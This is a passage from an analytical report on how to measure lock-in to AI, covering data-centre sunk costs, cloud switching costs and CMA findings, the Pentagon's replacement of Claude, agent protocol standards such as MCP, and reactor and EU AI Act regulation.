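| Power supply | $7.0bn | 20 years | Factories and other large users of electricity | 50% | 30% |
| Building, cooling and other | $7.6bn | 20 years | Ordinary data centres | 25% | 10% |
| Total | $47.0bn | | | $21.6bn | $6.1bn |
| **Sunk-cost ratio** | | | | **54%** | **87%** |

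The 50 percent recovery rate for chips is based on the H100, whose reported resale price is about half its price when new. That evidence is weak, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) says its used-chip prices do not come from observed sales. Kermani and Ma's 31 percent for business services, a category that includes data processing, suggests that 50 percent may be too high. Each 10-point change in the chips' recovery rate changes the whole ratio by 7 points.

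The 50 percent for the power supply is the recovery rate for electricity and gas companies, and the 25 percent for the building is close to the rate for communications firms. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* draws a comparison with an old mill that was valuable for its power connection, water access and space for heavy equipment, not for its building. The last column and the 20-year lives are assumptions, since no whole AI industry has ever sold off its assets.

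Foxconn's expected costs show how strong the lock-in is. It expects to spend $1.3 billion a year on electricity, while its hardware depreciates by about six times as much, or $7.8 billion. Once the centre is open, closing it would save only the electricity, wages, repairs and any resale value the chips would lose in another year. If the chips have no buyers, a competing way of doing the same work has to cost less than the electricity, wages and repairs to justify switching, and these may be a small fraction of the centre's full cost.

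### How the ratio misleads

An investment can have a high sunk-cost ratio and still lock a firm in only briefly. Restaurants recover only 15 percent of the value of their stock because most of it is fresh food. Their sunk-cost ratio for stock is therefore 85 percent, but the food commits them to a menu for a few days at most.

The same problem arises with a data centre's chips. Suppose they are worn out or obsolete after six years, and the owner has not yet replaced them. The building and power supply, with 14 of their 20 years left, would be worth $10.2 billion, of which a single departing owner could recover $3.8 billion. The sunk share has risen from 54 to 63 percent, while the amount sunk has fallen from $25.4 billion to $6.4 billion. This is the cheapest time to leave, but an assessor watching only the ratio would conclude the opposite. The amount sunk and the years until the next big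 renewal should be reported alongside the ratio. Costs also depend heavily on working life. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt centre with an earlier Nvidia system, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Resale values can also fall when many firms sell at once. According to *Does Industry-Wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms*, creditors recover less from a failed firm when its whole industry is in distress and its competitors are short of cash, particularly if other industries can't easily use the assets. Kermani and Ma found a milder effect, with recovery falling only about 1.5 points when an industry's sales growth was 10 points lower. But they measured ordinary good and bad years, when most potential buyers survive.

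AI chips look especially likely to lose their resale value. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar argued that buyers of used chips need power, cooling and expertise, and that the firms with these are largely the ones that would be selling. New generations arrive roughly every year and do more work for the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an owner may earn more by replacing old chips that still work. He pointed to H100 rental prices, which had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

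Rents then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. Kshirsagar seems to have been wrong about how soon demand for old chips would fade, but the recovery does not undermine his point about who the buyers are. High resale values in a boom depend on other firms wanting to stay in AI, so they would probably fall if many owners left. They make leaving look cheap when few owners want to leave. An assessor concerned with lock-in to AI as such should use the ratio for the case in which all owners leave, and treat today's resale prices as evidence only about a single owner leaving.

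Most organisations that use AI own none of these assets. A hospital that rents note-writing software has almost nothing sunk in chips, while its supplier, or the supplier's data-centre operator, may have billions. The ratio therefore mainly indicates how long suppliers will keep their equipment running. Sunk investment affects users through prices, because an operator with no better use for its chips will keep selling as long as revenue covers the avoidable cost. If demand is lower than expected, AI services could become cheaper for some years, and secretaries would have to compete with services priced too low to cover the cost of building new data centres.

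## Measuring the cost of switching

An organisation that rents its AI still has to spend money and time to change supplier. This switching cost has six main parts. The hospital in the earlier example could change supplier in five months for 0.5 percent of its annual budget. If that budget is £200 million, the switch would cost £1 million, which might be divided as in this invented breakdown.

| Part | What the hospital pays for | Cost | Months |
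|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Connecting the new software to patient records and redoing templates | £300,000 | 1–2 |
| Data transfer | Moving old notes and recordings out of the supplier's systems | £20,000 | 2 |
| Recertification | Safety and privacy checks on the new software | £150,000 | 3–5 |
| Retraining | Teaching doctors and office staff to use it | £250,000 | 4–5 |
| Lost output | Appointments the hospital cannot offer while staff learn | £200,000 | 4–5 |
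| Contract penalty | Ending the old contract early | £80,000 | – |
| Total | | £1,000,000 | 5 |

The total cost of switching is the sum of the costs of its parts, but the parts overlap in time, and the slowest is not necessarily the most expensive. If recertification took fifteen months instead of three, the cost might hardly change, but the move would take seventeen months and exceed the hospital's twelve-month limit.

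Some costs also continue after the move. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud computing, which lets customers rent computing power and storage. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers did, and that they passed on at least part of the cost to their customers. A customer that leaves Microsoft's cloud but keeps its software may therefore pay more every year, which a list of one-off costs would miss.

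### Four ways to estimate it

An engineering estimate adds up the cost of each part of a switch before anyone makes it, as in the table. It needs an inventory of everything that depends on the old system, and it is the only one of the four methods that works for a switch nobody has tried.

The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* gives a partial estimate of this kind for egress fees, which cloud providers charge customers for moving data out. It compares the fee for moving all of a customer's data once with the customer's annual cloud costs, and explains why the result is probably too low. Suppose a customer spends £1 million a year on cloud services, but only £100,000 on the data-heavy work it wants to move. A £20,000 fee is 2 percent of the whole bill but 20 percent of the cost of that work. A customer that runs both clouds during the move may also pay to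 send data between them many times. However, the CMA used list prices, which tends to overstate the fee for any customer with a discount.

Another method is to count how many customers switch. This requires several years of customer records and a rule for what counts as a switch. The CMA's *Appendix H Prevalence of switching methodology* inferred switches from changes in spending at the three largest providers between 2020 and 2022. It set the threshold for leaving at an 85 percent fall in spending, because the revenue involved dropped steeply beyond that point. Under such a rule, a customer that moves 60 percent of its work to a rival does not count as having switched. The CMA treated the result as a general magnitude rather than a precise estimate.

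A third method, proposed by the economist Oz Shy in 2002, infers switching costs from prices and market shares. He applied it to Israeli mobile phone companies and Finnish banks. Suppose two suppliers both charge 100, and one has 80 customers and the other 20. If switching were free, the small supplier could charge 99, win everyone and take in 9,900 instead of 2,000. Since it does not, Shy infers that the large supplier's customers must find it costly to switch. A switching cost of 80 would explain why the small supplier keeps its price at 100, because it would have to charge 20 to attract them, and 100 customers paying 20 bring in the same 2,000. The same reasoning gives the small supplier's customers a switching cost of 20.

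The method uses data that are easy to get, but it attributes too much to switching costs. In its simplest form, it assumes that serving a customer costs nothing. If serving a customer costs 60, the two estimates fall from 80 and 20 to 32 and 8. The formula would also produce a switching cost if suppliers left prices alone to avoid a price war, or if customers simply liked their current supplier. When prices are equal, it always assigns the higher cost to the larger supplier's customers, so a supplier's growth alone would look like growing lock-in.

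Repeat purchases offer a more direct comparison. In 1993 the economist Shane Greenstein published a study of mainframe purchases by US federal agencies. Agencies tended to return to a supplier whose machines they already had, even after he accounted for other reasons an agency and a supplier might suit each other. Compatibility with the existing machines helped explain the choice.

A supplier's advantage with its existing customers can be converted into a dollar estimate of the switching cost. Suppose a supplier wins 50 percent of its bids to agencies that are new to it and 80 percent of its bids to agencies that own its machines. If a 10 percent discount raises a rival's chance of winning by 15 points, the supplier's 30-point advantage is worth a discount of about 20 percent, or $200,000 on a $1 million computer. But agencies differ in lasting ways, and one that needs fast scientific calculation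 may choose the same supplier every time because that supplier's machines suit the work best. A researcher who doesn't account for such differences will mistake a preference for a switching cost.

| Method | What it needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering estimate | An inventory of everything that depends on the old system | Too low if work is undocumented; open to the interests of whoever prepares it |
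| Observed switching rate | Several years of customer records | Satisfied customers look locked in; partial moves go uncounted |
| Prices and market shares | Prices, customer numbers and the cost of serving a customer | Too high if profits have other causes |
| Repeat purchases | Many purchase records, with details of what each buyer needed | Too high if buyers have lasting preferences |

The engineering estimate has a large advantage for early warning, because the other methods need a market old enough to have produced records. Shy's and Greenstein's methods also compare one seller with another, so they can measure provider lock-in but not the cost of giving up a technology altogether.

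### Satisfied customers and trapped ones

Less than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's final decision. At 1 percent, about 90 percent of customers would still be with the same provider after ten years. The rate would be equally low if nearly everyone were happy with their provider. Customers' spending on cloud services also grew by nearly 30 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, so many may have arrived too recently to have had a reason to leave.

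The CMA's *Appendix O* reports the reasons large customers gave for staying with their providers. One that had never considered switching said its provider had continued to meet and exceed its requirements. Another had been "broadly satisfied" at first, but later found its provider less willing to recognise its existing business and more interested in terms that increased the customer's dependence. An early survey would have recorded this customer as satisfied, although leaving would probably already have been costly. Satisfied customers can face high switching costs, which begin to matter when they become dissatisfied.

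Researchers can tell the two apart by finding the customers who would prefer another provider and counting how many of them move. The yearly switching rate is the same in both invented markets below.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would prefer another provider | 15 | 300 |
| Switched this year | 9 | 9 |
| Switching rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of those wanting to leave who left | 60% | 3% |

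Customers in Market A are content, while those in Market B are locked in. The wording of the survey question matters because people who think leaving is hopeless may never seriously consider it. The CMA gave more weight to customers who had considered switching, since they knew more about the obstacles. But it also noted that a customer might look at the technical work, give up, and never ask about fees. "Would you choose this provider again if you were starting today?" is therefore a better question than "Have you considered switching?"

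First-time buyers provide a cross-check on estimates of switching costs because they have nothing to move. If they mostly choose rivals while existing customers stay with their provider, switching costs are probably holding the existing customers back. In the cloud market, the CMA's data on new customers suggested that Microsoft and AWS would keep their leading positions, so many new customers still seem to choose them. Some presumably prefer these providers, although Microsoft's software prices may also influence their choice.

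The CMA nevertheless concluded that commercial and technical barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is what customers said about the barriers, not the switching rate of below 1 percent. Many thought the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

### Fees are the easiest part to regulate

Regulators have concentrated on egress fees, which are visible and simple to ban, but these fees are a small part of the cost of switching for many customers. One customer told the CMA that the fees had never exceeded 0.5 percent of its monthly bill and that the main cost of switching was time and effort. Another said they were not among its top five considerations. In interviews that the research firm Jigsaw carried out for the CMA, customers cited technical problems more often than fees. Fees matter more to customers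 that store a lot of data. One customer moving from Google to AWS said they had influenced which data it took along.

The larger obstacles are that providers' services differ and that staff know only one provider's services. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) quotes OVHcloud, a smaller provider, as calling technical barriers the most important obstacle because they take so many resources to overcome. OVHcloud has an interest in saying so, but Jigsaw's interviews support the claim.

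As of October 2026, the EU's Data Act limits what cloud providers may charge a departing customer to what the move costs the provider, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, IBM planned to follow this timetable for its EU customers but not to offer the at-cost rate in the UK. The Act's definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties, and a ban on charges does not reduce the customer's own spending on rewriting and retraining.

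In July 2025, an inquiry by the UK's CMA recommended that the regulator prioritise formal investigations of AWS and Microsoft, which could have led to binding rules. The CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed in March 2026 to drop egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds.

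*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. It has also proposed bringing Microsoft's business software under its strictest digital rules, with a decision due by February 2027, and intends to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open.

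The end of the fees is a useful test of an engineering estimate. If fees were holding many customers back, the switching rate should rise clearly above 1 percent in the next few years. If it does not, other switching costs matter more or customers are content. A rise would be harder to interpret, because both companies now offer AI tools that help with a move, and the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work at least somewhat. Switching costs estimated today may therefore be too high for 2028, even without new rules.

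### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The US Department of Defense is a rare example of a large organisation that had to leave an AI supplier by a set date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. The department then demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

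On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March he formally declared Claude's presence in the department's systems a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

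Replacing Claude was difficult partly because it was built into other companies' products. Maven, the Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Reuters reported on 4 March that Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of the software, but Reuters could not determine how long this would take.

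In a report in Military Times two weeks later, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

In the meantime, staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks that Claude had done, such as querying large datasets. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had built to sift through data. Several people complained that the alternatives were worse. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

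The deadline passed in late August with Claude still in use. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Six days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no operational impact. The replacements he named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s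 AI*).

Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, saying that the department was still using Claude in the week before its announcement, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in military operations against Iran. They considered it critical for sorting large amounts of information, and several described its use through Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

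These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Michael had allowed for a remaining 10 percent, and the BBC's sources do not make clear whether the use in the final week ran through Maven. If it did, Michael was wrong to say that Maven had moved months earlier. The sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, and some may have liked Claude and resented the order. Michael was defending the department's decision, and Sankar had a commercial reason to call the change painless because Palantir sells the ability to change models.

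Missions may also continue with "no operational impact" while the people supporting them do more work. If analysts spend extra hours in Excel to deliver a briefing on time, those hours are part of the department's switching cost. None of the officials or companies involved gave a figure for that time or for the rebuilding, so the total cost remains unknown.

### What the case says about forecasts

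The department made its announcement just over seven months after Hegseth's deadline order, which had allowed six. Saunders estimated 12 to 18 months for certification alone. If that estimate is applied to the whole change, it was too high by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.5. An assessor who relied on it and used a limit of twelve months would have wrongly judged the department to be at or past the point of irreversibility.

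This case does not show that experts always exaggerate switching costs. Saunders was describing one component, presumably under normal procedures, whereas Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked". A department that controls its own approvals can shorten them when its leaders want to, but a hospital bound by a regulator's rules cannot. An estimate should therefore include the conditions it assumes, such as "fifteen months if the usual checks apply".

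The seven months are also an unreliable measure of the work involved, because staff who waited for a settlement slowed the change without making it harder. The courts gave them some reason to wait. A federal judge in California set aside a related ban on Anthropic on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington did not uphold the Pentagon's main ban until 25 September. Ten days later, the department announced that it had finished. But the change may also have been quick because the department's leaders accepted losses that an ordinary customer would avoid. The cloud customers who told the CMA that switching wasn't worth the cost had not been ordered to switch.

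Organizations could forecast a switch better if they first moved a small but typical piece of work and timed each part. The Pentagon could have done this with one Maven workflow in 2025, before the dispute, and might have learned how long a replacement model took to certify and how much of the code developers had to rewrite. A trial would not have shown how staff would behave under a contested order, which is probably the hardest part to predict.

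A second change of supplier might well cost less than the first. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, and according to Sankar, people building AI applications for the department now choose models from several suppliers. If so, the cost of leaving Claude is a poor guide to the cost of leaving OpenAI, for example, in 2028. The case is better evidence of what switching costs organisations that have built their systems around one model.

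The Pentagon replaced one AI with another, so its experience measures only provider lock-in. Staff worked by hand in Excel only as a stopgap, and the little available evidence suggests a deeper dependence on AI itself. One official told Vincent that staff may no longer bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, the old method would have taken 4,000 working hours. Sankar has a commercial interest in this comparison, but even if it overstates the gain tenfold, a planning staff that gave up AI would need a hundred times as many working hours for the same task.

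## Reading standards and regulation

A technical standard is a specification that different makers follow so that their products work together. If two AI models follow the same standard for connecting to other software, an organisation can switch between them more cheaply. Standards make suppliers easier to replace, but they also give everyone who builds to them a reason to stay with the kind of technology they describe. Regulation can also discourage switching to another technology, because laws may require a standard or assume that people use the existing one.

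### A ladder for scoring standards

A standard usually gains its hold in stages, which an assessor can treat as the rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | What it adds to reversal cost | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Committee formed | Little: members' staff time, and plans that begin to assume a common design | Membership lists and meeting records |
| Standard published | Products and manuals that follow the specification | The dated specification and its list of changes |
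| Independent implementations | Several makers would have to change together | Products from unrelated makers that pass the same tests |
| Reference in procurement | Suppliers that drop the standard lose sales, and contracts fix it for years | Tender documents and long-term purchasing contracts |
| Legal requirement | Someone has to change the law first | Statutes, regulations and official guidance |

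The assessor gives one point for each rung and records the date on which the standard reached it. If a law accepts the standard as one way to comply but allows others, the last rung earns half a point. A standard may reach the rungs in a different order, since a company can publish a specification long before anyone forms a committee. The total can only rank standards, because one rung can cost many times as much as another.

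The upper rungs mostly lengthen the time it takes to leave a standard, while the technical work stays the same. Suppose all the hospitals in a country connect their AI note-writing software through one standard interface and want to abandon it. If the standard has reached only the third rung, the software makers might need eight months to rewrite their products. If purchasing contracts also require the interface and have up to three years to run, the last hospital is free after three years, unless it pays a penalty. If the law requires it too, and changing the law takes two years, hospitals will keep signing three-year contracts until the change, so the last one is free after five years.

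A high score means a standard would be hard to drop, but it does not guarantee that people use it. Governments once required OSI network standards in their purchasing, but the internet's protocols became dominant anyway. The assessor should therefore check whether customers are running the products counted on the third rung.

### What a shared interface does to dependence

Suppose a hospital uses four AI models to run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in other software. The agents work in ten systems, such as patient records, bookings and billing. If every model connects to every system in its own way, the hospital needs 40 connections, and replacing one model means writing ten new ones. With a common interface, each model and each system needs only one connection, for a total of 14, and replacing a model means writing one.

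The common interface also makes it easy to connect more systems. If the hospital connects 40, changing supplier still takes one new connection, but giving up AI now means finding people to do the agents' work in 40 systems instead of ten. The assessor should therefore read a rising score on the ladder as good news for a hospital worried about its supplier, but as a possible warning for one worried about depending on AI at all.

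This is only a possible warning because the interface leaves in place the screens staff use to make bookings or send bills. If staff still use those screens, the hospital can go back to them. The number of connected systems that staff no longer operate directly is therefore a better measure of dependence on AI than the total number of connected systems.

### The protocols that connect AI agents to tools

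The leading interface of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a standard way to reach tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all adopted it, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. Google introduced another protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), in April 2025 to let agents pass tasks to one another. For example, a customer-service agent might use MCP to look up an account and A2A to hand the case to a billing agent that can issue a refund. IBM had a competing protocol but merged it into A2A within months.

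MCP has reached the first three rungs. The specification came first, and the committee followed in December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation to look after MCP and two related projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 146 member organisations in February and named a director at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as chair of its governing board. By October it had 305 members, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Its executive director said that agents were "becoming institutional infrastructure". He has an interest in saying so, but banks are joining as well as software companies, which matters to an assessor concerned with dependence on AI itself.

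The evidence for independent implementations is mixed. The Agentic AI Foundation scheduled a conference talk for April 2026 on testing ten MCP software kits against the specification, but kits maintained by the project itself would be weak evidence of independence. Huawei is a better example. According to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*, its open-source agent platform includes its own kits for MCP and A2A, and its agent infrastructure runs entirely on Huawei's processors. OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all launched agent platforms within two weeks in September 2026, and all three adopted MCP despite using different processors and training different models.

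A fair score for MCP is three out of five, because no comparable evidence supports a four or a five. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined the foundation in October, but its membership does not oblige any agency to buy products that use MCP. Companies do not need a licence or a certificate to adopt the protocol.

Download figures are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. MCP's kits passed 97 million downloads a month by February 2026, and The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*, a promotional article, reported more than 110 million in May. Automated systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, so these totals don't show how many users there are. Downloading a free kit also doesn't commit anyone to using it.

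The protocol's latest version offers a better test of lock-in. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the specification of 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier standard. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed MCP for a single application that kept a lasting connection open to a program on the same computer. The release candidate dropped these sessions to suit large systems spread across many servers. An assessor can check how many tools still use the old version a year later. If many do, even modest changes to the standard are difficult. If nearly all have updated, the result is less informative, because updating is easier than leaving MCP altogether.

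MCP also does not remove all provider lock-in. Besides connecting customers to tools, OpenAI's platform manages their long-running sessions and coordinates groups of agents for them. A customer that relies on session management or agent coordination would have to rebuild it elsewhere, even if every tool connection could move unchanged.

### Two kinds of regulatory dependence

Regulatory dependence can mean that rules are written for a particular technology, so anyone who wants to use a different one must get the rules changed or obtain an exception. It can also mean that a public body needs the technology to do its own work. A country can have either kind without the other.

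For the first kind, the assessor can count the provisions that name the technology and divide by the number that a user of the alternative would have to consider. But a rule can favour a technology without naming it. *Prisoners of our own Device* (Cave 2009) describes auctions of radio spectrum in the 2.6 GHz band, which two mobile technologies could use. One of them, LTE, needed pairs of frequencies 120 MHz apart, and most auctions set aside a fixed share of the band for such pairs. This could give the more mature technology a lasting advantage, whether or not it was better. A search for "LTE" in the auction rules might have found nothing, so the assessor also has to ask engineers working on the alternative which rules they could not meet.

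For the second kind, the measure is the share of an agency's statutory tasks (those required by law) that run on the technology. Suppose a benefits office has 40 such tasks and uses AI in 12 of them, or 30 percent. If those 12 account for 80 percent of its decisions, 30 percent understates its dependence. If the office could do seven of the 12 by hand within the legal deadlines, only five tasks, or 12.5 percent, depend on AI. All three figures are useful, but the last comes closest to measuring lock-in.

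A deadline can make software hard to give up even if no law mentions the software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has new deadlines of 12 to 18 months for reactor licensing decisions, and one recent application ran to 14,000 pages. If a regulator came to depend on AI to read such applications in time, it would have to ask for longer deadlines before it could stop using AI.

Regulators can also come to depend on the industry for information. Cave points out that when an industry polices itself, the body it sets up to do so often becomes the main source of information about its own performance. Outsiders then find it hard to judge that performance, and governments are unlikely to take back the power to regulate. A regulator that could check AI products only with tools from the companies that make them would be in a similar position.

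### Counting the rules for American reactors

Nearly all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the licensing rules known as Part 50 in 1956, and in 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added Part 52, which lets a company apply for one licence to build and operate a plant. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that Part 50 was "built around light-water reactor technology", although many new designs are not light-water reactors.

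In a draft white paper that does not represent the agency's official position, NRC staff marked which of these rules apply to reactors that are not light-water reactors (NRC, 2021). Counting some subsections separately, the list has 74 entries from section 50.2 to section 50.54, which divide as follows.

| Staff's classification | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to other reactors, sometimes with conditions | 57 | 77% |
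| Does not apply to any other reactor | 11 | 15% |
| Discussed separately as a rule that may need an exemption | 5 | 7% |
| Requirements dating from the Three Mile Island accident, listed separately | 1 | 1% |

A search for rules written only for light-water reactors would find the 11, but these cause other designs relatively little trouble because an applicant need not address them. The staff would still check, where necessary, that the design achieves their safety purpose. The five are more awkward because they set goals for every reactor but describe conditions or methods specific to light-water reactors. One concerns pressurised thermal shock, the stress on a hot, pressurised reactor vessel when it cools suddenly, although a sodium-cooled reactor runs at low pressure. The staff also expected some of the 57 to serve no purpose for particular designs.

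A company in this position can ask for an exemption. It has to show that the exemption is allowed by law, poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with national security, and that at least one of a list of special circumstances applies. The NRC can also write an order or a rule for a single project. This kind of regulatory dependence therefore adds paperwork and uncertainty to each application but does not prohibit the alternative.

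TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming shows how far an applicant can get under the old rules. TerraPower (2024) asked for four exemptions from Part 50. On 4 March 2026, two years after the application, the NRC authorised a construction permit, its first approval of a commercial non-light-water design in more than 40 years. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the agency granted four exemptions, three at TerraPower's request and one on the staff's initiative. They covered fuel handling, emergency cooling, the method of classifying safety equipment and the company's financial qualifications. The financial exemption has no obvious connection with the type of reactor, so even a count of exemptions overstates how much the rules assume a light-water design.

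The NRC finished its technical review in less than 18 months, nine months faster than it first estimated. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, noted that the agency had sped up without major changes to its regulations, and credited a 2024 law that updated its mission. How officials apply the rules may therefore matter as much as the rules.

But this applicant was unusually well supported. The Department of Energy had offered the project up to $2 billion, and the company spent years in discussions with the NRC before applying. It also reduced the NRC's work by separating the turbines and heat storage from the reactor, and argued that about two-thirds of the plant came under Wyoming's authority. A count of exemptions leaves out companies that gave up before applying.

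### The move to technology-neutral rules

Congress ordered a framework for all types of reactor in 2019, and the NRC called the result Part 53.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Congress passes the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, with a deadline of December 2027 |
| 2020 | The NRC begins work |
| March 2023 | Staff produce a draft proposal |
| March 2024 | The commissioners order changes to the draft |
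| 31 October 2024 | The NRC publishes the proposed rule |
| 25 March 2026 | The NRC issues the final rule |
| 29 April 2026 | Part 53 takes effect |

The new framework took effect about seven years after the law, although the NRC finished well before its deadline. To include regulation in the reversal cost, an assessor could use two years for one well-funded applicant with exemptions and seven for a general change. The two years cover only permission to build, and TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

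Applicants under Part 53 no longer need exemptions from requirements written for light-water reactors. The framework is optional and does not require existing plants to change anything. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. Regulators can therefore license alternatives without repealing the old rules, which is probably why the change was politically feasible.

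Rules that name no technology can still favour one. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. Such estimates will generally be easier to support for designs with decades of operating records than for new ones. Part 53 may therefore replace a formal advantage for light-water reactors with a smaller one based on operating experience.

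As of October 2026, the rules are still changing. On 1 July the NRC proposed a 553-page package that would revise Parts 50, 52 and 53 and several others. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commissioners expect to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October the NRC also finalised a rule that lets companies use test data from federal demonstration reactors in commercial applications. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* says applicants must still identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor. The rule could help new designs build the records they lack.

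The best evidence that Part 53 has weakened the lock-in to light-water reactors would be more applications for other designs, especially from companies without large federal grants. Counting the provisions that no longer mention light water would show only that the NRC had changed its rules.

### European AI standards and the cost of compliance

The EU's AI Act started at the top of the ladder, because the law existed before its standards. If a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that the system meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Suppliers can show compliance in other ways, so the legal rung would earn half a point.

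In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation. The bodies then aimed to have the main standards ready by late 2026, but the drafts were still only at the first stage. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An assessor can check the Official Journal, where a citation would show that a standard had gained its legal role.

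Compliance duties may favour established suppliers because much of the cost is fixed. If documentation and testing cost €500,000, an established supplier with 1,000 customers has to recover €500 from each, while a newcomer with ten has to recover €50,000 from each. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite research arguing that compliance costs can reinforce concentration, and other work warning that the Act passes part of the regulator's job to standards bodies that suppliers influence. Nuclear licensing offers some indirect evidence that companies may also gain from having already been through a review. The NRC reportedly used 60 percent fewer staff resources to review Kairos Power's second application for test reactors than its first, because it could build on what it had learned.

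However, a published standard gives a small supplier a clear target that it would otherwise have to pay lawyers to define. The Act also offers smaller companies simpler documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. TerraPower shows that a newcomer can get through a demanding process, though it needed a great deal of public money. Nobody can yet measure the Act's effect on competition among suppliers of high-risk systems, because their duties under it do not apply yet.

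The effect probably also depends on the kind of duty. Burnat and Davidson model a supplier that must meet a fixed documentation requirement. If its customers cannot easily leave, they gain little from finding faults, so they check less, and the supplier does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the supplier does nothing. It falls to 37 percent when switching costs are high and to 27 percent when they are low, although the supplier's paperwork is the same. With both low switching costs and independent audits, it falls to zero. The figures depend on illustrative parameters, but the argument supports rules on portability and audits over more documentation.

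An assessor can now count the suppliers in each high-risk market and measure the share of sales that goes to recent entrants, then repeat both measurements after the duties begin. A fall in new entrants would support the concern about incumbents, unless entry fell equally in comparable markets outside the EU.

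## Counting trained people and the skills being lost

Even if rules and standards allow a change, someone who gives up a technology needs people who can do the work without it. The number of people who can still work the older way therefore helps to set the reversal cost. It is easy to confuse with the number who work on the new technology, such as AI engineers. Growth in the number of these specialists is a sign of momentum, because they have careers to protect and employers plan around them.

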